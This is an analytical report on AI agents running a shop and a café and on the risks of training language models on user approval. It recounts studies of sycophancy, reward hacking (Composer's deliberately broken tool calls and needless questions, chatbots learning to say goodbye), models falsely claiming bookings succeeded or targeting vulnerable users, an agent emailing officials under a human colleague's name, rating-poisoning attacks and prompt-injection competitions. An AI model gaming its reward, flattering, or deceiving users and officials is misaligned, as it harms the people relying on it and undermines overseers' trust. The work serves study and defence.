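The guarantee matters because both businesses have done badly, and an ordinary employer in this position might have cut its staff. After about five months, the shop had a little over $60,000 of its $100,000 left and had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI itself had cost about as much as the shop had earned. The café attracted 50 to 80 customers a day in its first weeks, but by November it recorded fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of these days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café,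 still can’t turn a profit* (2026). By then Mona ran on a newer OpenAI model. It had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer to avoid waste, and hungry customers were walking out, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026).

But guaranteed pay doesn't prevent every harm. One of the café's baristas told AFP that Mona messaged him throughout the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs replied that examining such issues was part of the experiment, and that the company would have stepped in if Mona had set a poor salary (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). In San Francisco, Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law, according to etailment.

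### Who knows, and who can refuse

People meet these agents in very different positions:

| Person | How they learn about the agent | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer at Andon Market | They call Luna from an iPad to pay | Leave without buying |
| Employee | At the latest, when they start work | Resign, at the cost of a job |
| Job applicant | Luna may tell them, especially if they ask | Withdraw, if they know |
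| Supplier | It depends on what the agent writes | Refuse orders, though usually after some have gone wrong |
| Official | It depends on what the agent writes, and Mona wrote as a human | Return an application, but only after reading it |

Customers have the least to complain about. They learn about the agent before they pay, a visit takes a few minutes, and many come out of curiosity. They can also use a telephone in the café to ask Mona questions. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) suggests that some customers may still not realise an AI runs the café, but a clear sign at the entrance would fix this cheaply.

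However, a notice mainly covers the risks people would expect from reading it. In *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026), Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. A customer who buys a coffee from an AI-run café hasn't agreed to lower food safety standards, so the operator still has to keep the food safe.

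Employees know much more about the agent than customers do, but the terms of their work can change after they accept the job. Luna can watch staff through the security cameras, and Moneywise reports that it once updated the handbook after seeing an employee use a phone during a quiet period. Someone who agreed in April to work for an AI may not have expected this.

Suppliers are a mixed case. Luna's orders bring them money, and *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, reports that some stop replying. A supplier doesn't need much protection from a polite first enquiry. It has more reason to complain if it accepts an account, plans around the orders and then has to sort out a series of emergencies.

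Officials have the least choice, because they can't turn away an applicant for being tiresome. They also serve the public, so the time they spend on one applicant may make others wait longer.

A notice gives people a choice only if it arrives before the agent has taken their time. The email to Pike identified its sender as an AI and warned that conversations would be public by default, but he could read this only after receiving it. The notice also needs to name whoever is responsible. The email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

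### What approval would cost a trial

Human approval is weaker than consent. If a Sage employee had needed to approve the email to Pike, Pike still wouldn't have agreed to receive it. But the employee would have had to decide whether Pike would welcome it, and might have decided not to send it.

Andon Labs already used human approval in its vending-machine trials. The email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was blocked, but Andon Labs could still publish it as evidence of poor judgement. Its disagreement with Willison is therefore about how many actions need approval.

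The most obvious drawback is the labour. If an agent proposes 60 outbound actions a day and each takes a minute to review, somebody has to spend an hour a day reviewing them. That is practical for one café, but not for a company running hundreds. People who approve message after message may also stop reading them carefully, in which case the review still takes their time but provides little protection.

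Delay is a bigger problem, because it can change the behaviour the trial is meant to measure. Andon Labs describes an agent whose human colleagues handled refunds by hand. When they didn't respond for about half an hour, the agent declared a "nuclear payment" crisis and filled its records with meaningless notes and tasks. Mona's suppliers have daily deadlines, so a slow reviewer could cause missed deliveries that later look like the agent's fault. A trial would need to record how long each approval took and exclude failures that the wait caused.

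Requiring approval also prevents the operator from seeing what a blocked action would have led to. If a reviewer had stopped the street sketch, Andon Labs would have learned that Mona draws places it has never seen, but not how it responds when the police object. The proposals still provide a good measure of autonomy. Suppose an agent proposes 400 outbound actions in a month, and the reviewer approves 360 unchanged, edits 25 and rejects 15. By the reviewer's standards, the agent could have acted alone 90% of the time, and the operator has 40 failures to study. The operator needs to save each proposal before anyone edits it, or the agent will appear more capable than it is.

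The agent must also be unable to bypass the reviewer. Willison first thought Sage should have disabled the email accounts instead of relying on a prompt. He then realised that the agents had unrestricted use of a computer and could register for free email elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary. A stricter design would hold outgoing emails in a queue and stop agents from submitting messages or forms on other websites. But this would prevent agents from doing many of the open-ended tasks that AI Village exists to observe.

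### Which actions could be exempt

Approving everything would be wasteful, since many actions affect nobody outside the trial and others affect people who have already agreed. A workable rule could look like this:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Reading public websites, planning, writing drafts | No approval |
| Answering a customer who contacted the agent and knows what it is | No approval, unless the answer promises something expensive or risky |
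| Messaging staff during working hours | No approval |
| Ordering from a supplier that has agreed to deal with an agent | No approval within fixed limits on price and frequency |
| Writing to a stranger for the first time | Approval |
| Correcting or cancelling an order | Approval, from someone available at short notice |
| Applying to a public authority or signing a contract | Approval |
| Rejecting a job applicant or dismissing an employee | Approval |
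| Writing under a real person's name without their consent | Forbidden |

This illustration goes further than Willison's short proposal, but the known incidents suggest that it would catch many problems. A limit of one order a day would have held back at least seven of the ten orders that Mona placed within 48 hours. Requiring approval for first contact would have covered the 300 emails and the letter to Pike. A reviewer would also have seen a colleague's name at the bottom of Mona's email to the licensing department.

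Asking suppliers in advance would reduce the amount of review and make their participation voluntary. When Mona opened an account, it could say that it was an AI, name a human contact and ask whether the supplier was willing to receive its orders. Some suppliers would refuse, and those that agreed would be unusually patient, so the trial would underestimate how much trouble an agent causes elsewhere. The job advertisement could give applicants the same information. This might put some of them off, as Luna feared, but Andon Labs would learn how many people are willing to work for an AI.

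## Does training on user approval produce better behaviour?

Users mostly approve of good work. They keep code that runs and complain about code that doesn't, so an agent trained on their approval will usually get better at its job. But users sometimes like an answer that is bad for them, or thank an agent without knowing that it failed. Training can make such cases common, even though they may be rare in the logs, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well.

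Developers usually mix approval with other rewards, and a small change in the mix can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for expected thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups make up 30% of the reward and accuracy the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

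### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a chatbot that about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the many signals OpenAI already used. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

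OpenAI called this an early assessment. It hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without the new reward based on user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

Before launch, the offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, found no serious problem, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

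OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was a mistake. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that such decisions are hard because a strange model can make testers doubt their own judgement. The results were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because thumbs-ups counted in both the training reward and the A/B test. A model that had learned to get them through flattery would do well on both.

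OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems such as deception or a bad personality can now block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, rely more on hands-on testing and try some updates early with volunteers. It kept ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

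### Meta's heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) published figures from a similar experiment at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used "Love Reactions", the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions to train a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights.

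The researchers kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts. Each version of the model then answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

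The goodbyes were reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, and the model learned to say goodbye. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

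The 28% gain is statistically significant but small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The researchers treat every prompt as independent, which understates the uncertainty if some people sent many prompts. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The main visible change was a more cheerful tone.

Helpfulness here is the score from another reward model, which Meta trained on expert annotators' preferences. Han and colleagues argue that a low weight on hearts gives a reasonable balance. That seems fair for the 0.1 version. However, they also describe the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

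Meta's reward model predicted approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

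OpenAI hoped a longer-term measure would help, and Meta chose hearts partly for their link with one, retention. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. However, the A/B test raised that share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, this would improve the odds by about 0.02% (1.08^0.0028 ≈ 1.0002). The link with retention is a reason to study hearts, but it is almost no evidence of whether the more cheerful chatbot was better for its users.

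### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

An average can also hide harm to a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers used the highest-rated conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated as negative ones. They trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and used the updated model in the next round.

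The researchers built four settings. The one closest to an agent at work was a booking assistant whose tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the other settings, the model learned to agree with extreme political views, to leave out the dangers of a risky action, and to encourage harmful habits in therapy-like conversations.

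At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. In the main version, the background details described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that description.

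Some invented numbers show why training would favour this:

| Model's advice | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for everyone | 90% | 20% | 88.6% |
| Harmful for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful only for susceptible users | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

The targeted version has the highest average. In an A/B test, it would look like an improvement of 1.4 percentage points, and the average would not show that one user in fifty was now getting dangerous advice.

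Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour didn't fall by much, although the models scored better on safety tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

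In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Such discouragement is harder for a filter to catch because it resembles ordinary advice. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned the harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

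Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were the same as the original's. A sycophancy test like the one OpenAI promised should catch a model that flatters everyone, but it could miss one that flatters only people with a particular history. The researchers suggest checking the model's answers to the kinds of users it trained on, which an outside evaluator usually can't do.

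The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Other language models played the users, following instructions about what to reward, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over longer conversations was too unstable to give clear results. The researchers chose not to run the experiment on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. Still, 2% of a large product's users could quite plausibly approve of bad advice sometimes.

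### Composer's two shortcuts

Cursor has seen reward hacking in a working agent. Jackson and colleagues describe two shortcuts that Composer learned during live training.

The first involved broken tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer sent a tool request in an invalid format. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

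Cursor doesn't publish its reward values, but suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is *p*, an honest attempt earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

If a success scores +1 and a failure scores −1, attempting a task with probability *p* of success has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1. This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so on those tasks Composer gets a higher expected reward by making a broken tool call, which scores 0. At *p* = 0.3, for example, a broken call avoids an expected reward of −0.4, but the user loses a 30% chance of getting the work done. Cursor responded by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

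Composer's second shortcut was to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began asking for clarification instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Clarifying questions were a harder problem than broken tool calls, because a question is sometimes useful and a broken tool call never is. If a question earned −1, Composer would guess what the user meant even when the request was ambiguous. With a smaller penalty, *c*, Composer would ask only when its expected reward for guessing, 2*p* − 1, was less than −*c*, where *p* is its chance of success. If *c* were 0.4, it would ask when *p* was below 30%. Jackson and colleagues don't say what change they made.

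Both shortcuts arise because the model can avoid a negative score by choosing an option that scores zero. Cursor had deliberately included such an option in Tab, its autocomplete feature, where programmers often wanted it to do nothing. Composer's users have asked for work to be done, so an agent that avoids the work isn't giving them what they want.

### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking more likely, since any part of the product that collects or processes feedback can have flaws. But they think hacking is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object. Each hack therefore helps developers find a flaw in the system. The researchers also argue that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model.

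That is true only if the reward captures what users want, and both of Composer's shortcuts worked because it didn't. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed programmers, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance couldn't affect training. Real use also produced the evidence of needless questions, but Cursor had to look outside the reward to find it, by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

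The argument for training on user approval is strongest for failures that users notice and dislike. A programmer whose agent keeps breaking its tools will complain or leave. The argument is much weaker for flattery. The people in OpenAI's A/B test saw the sycophantic answers and seemed to like them, so their approval favoured the flattery and couldn't reveal it as a failure.

OpenAI learned within two days of the full release that the model was misbehaving, partly from user feedback, which partly supports Cursor. Flattery may become irritating over repeated conversations, or a larger audience may include more people who object. But the update had reached everyone by then, and feedback that exposes a hack can come too late for users it has already harmed.

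Users also can't complain about a failure they don't know about. The simulated customer who believes a false booking confirmation is satisfied until the day of the flight, and by then the good rating may already have been used in training.

### Feedback that is easy to misread

Even sincere feedback is often a poor guide to whether an answer was good. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied feedback in the WildChat conversations and in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for answering a request it should have refused. A model trained to earn praise would learn to answer more such requests.

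Feedback is also hard to find automatically. The researchers labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand, then asked GPT-4o-mini to identify the ones that contained feedback. It found only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A small company that uses a cheap model to read its logs might train on many messages that contain no feedback.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. For one set it saw only the request, and for the other it also saw the old answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. With requests from WildChat, the average scores were:

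| Test and model | New answers written without the complaint | New answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench, Mistral | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on user complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short, two-part questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. One explanation the researchers give is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow the instructions.

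Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the graders are at fault. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with or without feedback explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B corrected 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong also helped, though less, which suggests that even a thumbs-down with no explanation has some value.

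In real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. But when a stronger Gemini model judged the two answers side by side, it more often preferred the one written without feedback. Even when only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. The judge seemed to favour better style over a correction it couldn't recognise.

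Liu and colleagues also relied on language models as graders, so their results may understate the value of complaints. But the reply from Don-Yehiya and colleagues doesn't fully settle how valuable complaints are for training, because they only had models revise answers and didn't train any. Their results on planted errors are convincing, because their automatic check for a fix agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81). Their results on real conversations are less convincing, because kappa was only 0.24.

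They also found that only 47.9% of real complaints should affect the answers other people get. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. That request is useful for the next reply to this user, but if a company trains a shared model on it, the model becomes slightly more likely to suggest vegan pasta to everyone.

### Learning from thanks, night after night

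Misread feedback does more damage when a model keeps learning from it. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this over periods from two weeks to a year. A small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in an artificial online shop. Each night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had selected. When the judge used the true outcomes, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

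In other runs, a second small model judged each attempt from the simulated customer's reaction. In three of these five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. On some tasks, the shopping model bought nothing, but the customers thanked it warmly for trying and the judge marked these attempts as successes. One to three such mistakes were enough to cause the drop, because there were few other training examples that night. Afterwards, the model hardly ever completed a purchase.

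Kongsilp then built a more careful judge, which first checked whether the customer's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of the runs that used true outcomes. But by day 60, these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their training examples were real successes. The judge was accepting only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 when true outcomes were used, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline. Scores also fell when the shopping model judged its own work without the customer's reaction, from an average of 55 after one week to 27 after two.

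In the shop, customers always knew whether they had got the right product. Kongsilp also tested the careful judge on a customer-service benchmark where customers can't see the database that records the result. The judge assessed the customers' satisfaction correctly, but in about 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had sincerely thanked it. Training on the judge's verdicts reduced the share of airline tasks that a larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, completed from 25% to 2%. When the same model was trained on true outcomes, its completion rate rose from 28% to 35%.

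The experiments used small models and simulated customers, and the customer-service test had only three runs per condition. Nightly training was also harmful in itself, since even the runs trained on true outcomes got worse across all the tasks combined. A company with a stronger model and much larger batches probably wouldn't see a collapse after one night, but the problem with training on users' thanks doesn't depend on the size of the model.

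Selecting training examples by user approval works much better for an agent that already succeeds often. In the retail tasks that Kongsilp checked before training, the judge detected approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. At these rates, an agent that succeeds at 10 tasks out of 100 would get 5 approved successes and 5.4 approved failures, so more than half of its training examples would be failures. An agent that succeeds at 80 would get 40 approved successes and 1.2 approved failures, so about 3% of its examples would be failures.

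For airline tasks, users expressed approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, perhaps because the right answer was sometimes to refuse the customer's request. At these rates, even an agent that succeeded at 80 out of 100 tasks would receive approval for more failures than successes (6 versus 4.8, on average). More feedback of this kind would only push training more consistently in the wrong direction. However, the company that runs the agent can check its database to see whether a flight was really cancelled before training on the customer's thanks.

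## Do bad-faith users improve a model or corrupt it?

A bad-faith conversation can improve a model or corrupt it, depending on how it is labelled. Suppose a customer talks a shop's agent into giving away a laptop and then clicks thumbs-up. If the company trains the agent on that rating, the agent becomes more likely to give away laptops. If an employee first replaces the rating with a note that the agent should have refused, the same conversation becomes a useful training example, or a test for the next version.

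The grateful customers in Kongsilp's simulations also produced wrong labels, but by accident. A bad-faith user can choose which answer to reward, repeat the vote and recruit friends, so a company can't count on the errors cancelling out.

### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 for people aged 18 to 24, and it was soon denying the Holocaust. BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft deactivated the chatbot within 24 hours. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

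PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay had learned phrases from its users, but that Lee didn't say how the attack worked. Tay may simply have repeated what people told it to say. The episode shows that a crowd can make a public chatbot post vile things within hours, but it is weaker evidence that the crowd changed the underlying model.

Meta planned for bad-faith users when it released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a public website where adults in the United States could talk to the model after agreeing to Meta's terms. They could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as "off topic" or "rude", and untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. Meta planned to train later versions on large batches of conversations instead of updating the model as people talked,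 which left time to look for abuse.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) found that about 30% of participants in the first three and a half months of data sent toxic messages or held adversarial conversations, for example to test or trick the model. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if software flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cutoff they admit is fairly arbitrary. The share seems to depend on publicity, since far fewer conversations were adversarial when Meta advertised the site on a small scale before the launch.

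Paid raters judged 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the others. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's messages, so they accounted for about 62% of the inappropriate ones. A company that deleted every adversarial conversation would lose most of its examples of inappropriate messages.

### The same conversations with different labels

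Xu and colleagues trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on these conversations in several ways. When they trained it to imitate the human side, the share of its replies that a reward model rated as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%.

The researchers then used the reward model to sort the bot's own messages into good ones to imitate and bad ones to avoid. They tried adding several kinds of safety example to this:

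| Training | Replies judged good | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Bot's messages sorted into good and bad | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus unsafe replies to avoid | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus one stock safe reply to hostile messages | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus varied safe replies to hostile messages | 87.7% | 99.4% |
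| The same, plus varied safe replies and examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Sorting messages by general quality improved the bot's replies but didn't make it safer. Showing it unsafe replies to avoid didn't help much either, because it often wrote incoherent messages instead. The researchers suggest it had learned what not to say without learning what to say.

The large gain came from keeping the hostile messages and replacing the bot's unsafe answer with a polite suggestion to change the subject. Given only one stock reply, the bot used it far too often, and its quality score fell sharply. Mentioning the topic in the reply helped, as did adding ordinary conversations in which the stock reply counted as a mistake.

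The 99.6% figure is probably too high, because the same safety classifier chose the unsafe messages for training and scored the results, and a stock reply is easy to classify as safe. But every version was trained on the same logs, so the choice of labels probably explains most of the difference between them.

### Separating helpers from trolls

Employees can't relabel every session by hand, so a company also needs to detect false labels automatically. Ju, Xu and colleagues built a test for this called SafetyMix in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). Simulated users supplied 200 messages, about ten each, and labelled each one safe or unsafe. A classifier learned from these labels and was then tested on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. In the main test, half the users were honest helpers and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

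To filter by example, Ju and colleagues divided the training data into parts. They trained a model on all but one part, had it predict the labels in the remaining part, and removed the examples where the user's label differed from the prediction. To filter by user, they counted how often each person disagreed with the predictions and removed everyone above a limit. They also combined the methods by removing the worst users completely and then removing suspicious examples from the rest. The classifier made these errors:

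| Filter | Honest users only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| By example | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| By user and example | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll examples | 4% | 8% | 5% |

A single disagreement is weak evidence of bad faith, so it helps to look at a user's record. Suppose the checking model disagrees with an honest user 20% of the time and with a troll 70% of the time. A filter that removes every disagreement loses 20% of the honest user's labels and keeps 30% of the troll's. If each user has labelled ten messages and the company instead removes users with at least five disagreements, it loses about 3% of the honest users and catches about 95% of the trolls.

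The real filters were less accurate, probably in part because the checking model had learned from the trolls' labels. Only 54% of the examples the combined filter removed were troll examples, and the rest were sound. Filtering only by user also discarded the labels that the trolls had got right.

Gaslight trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise as unsafe, and label them all safe. None of the methods Ju and colleagues tried worked better against them than no filter, and most did worse. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, which may be why the checking model couldn't detect the false labels. This is a serious weakness because Ju and colleagues consider such trolls realistic.

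In a test on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 users, a filter that considered a user's other messages found low-quality ones more accurately than a filter that judged each message alone. The test did not measure whether the filter could find false ratings.

When Xu and colleagues applied a user filter to the real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the accuracy of the resulting reward model rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on paid workers' ratings instead raised it to 88.8%, with about a quarter as many examples. Either few users gave deliberately false ratings, or the filter missed them. Xu and colleagues suspect that much of the feedback was sincere even in adversarial conversations. If so, the main problem was that honest feedback was noisy.

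### How many false ratings it takes

A more dangerous attacker would concentrate on one claim. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could plant one through ratings. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but had no access to the training system and couldn't write the answers directly. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. They then used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights:

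| What the attacker wanted | False ratings | Ordinary ratings | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a false statement about an invented creature | 200 | 1,800 | 51–65%, up from 5% |
| Choose false financial news | 200 | 1,800 | 80.7%, up from 34% |
| Choose false financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 73%, up from 34% |
| Write insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | 60% |
| State a false claim in its own words | 5,000 | 5,000 | 16% |

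The first three rows come from multiple-choice questions, which make the attack look more effective than it would be in normal use. When the model had to answer in its own words, false facts had almost no effect until there were very many of them. With up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them false, the model went back to its original answers.

The code result matters more for agents, since the model wrote the insecure code itself. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. A coding agent has seen plenty of insecure code, so a few ratings might be enough to make it write more of it.

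The researchers also repeated the experiment with DPO and report rates of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They call these results comparable to KTO's, but the effect looks much smaller, which suggests that the training method matters a lot. They tested only small open models, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine.

Theoretical results don't establish how many false ratings an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false preferences may need a large number of them to mislead a model. It also cites an attack that reverses only a small, carefully chosen subset of existing preferences, but this requires access to other people's stored preferences, which an ordinary user doesn't have. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026),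 which concerns training on stored human preferences, adds that these preferences affect the finished model indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict. An attacker may therefore waste many false ratings.

### Sixty votes on a rare topic

Suppose 40 honest people compare two answers to an obscure question, and 36 prefer the right one and 4 the wrong one. If someone then arranges 60 votes for the wrong answer, it leads by 64 to 36.

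If 40,000 honest people had rated the same two answers and split in the same proportion, the 60 votes would change the count from 36,000 against 4,000 to 36,000 against 4,060. The right answer's share would fall only from 90% to 89.9%.

If *n* honest people vote and a share *p* of them choose the right answer, an attacker needs more than *n*(2*p* − 1) votes to reverse the result. That means 33 votes against the 40 raters and 32,001 against the 40,000. Rare topics are therefore the easiest to attack, and agents deal with many of them, such as a little-used software library or a small supplier's returns policy.

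A large product's total number of ratings gives less protection than this suggests, because the 40,000 honest votes have to concern the same question. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 100 false ratings had a strong effect among 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers think this is because the ordinary ratings were about other subjects and pushed the model's weights in unrelated directions, while the false ratings all pushed the same way. Training also doesn't count votes like an election, so the threshold of 33 is only a rough guide.

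### Paying people to attack

A company can also invite attackers, tell them what counts as a success and pay them for achieving it. The newsroom trial of Claudius did something like this informally, with journalists whose newspaper paid them. Gray Swan AI, a security company, runs much larger public competitions with cash prizes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that ran for a month in spring 2025. Participants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden purchase. The agents' tools were simulated, so nobody lost any data or money. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition limited to attacks hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page:

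| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

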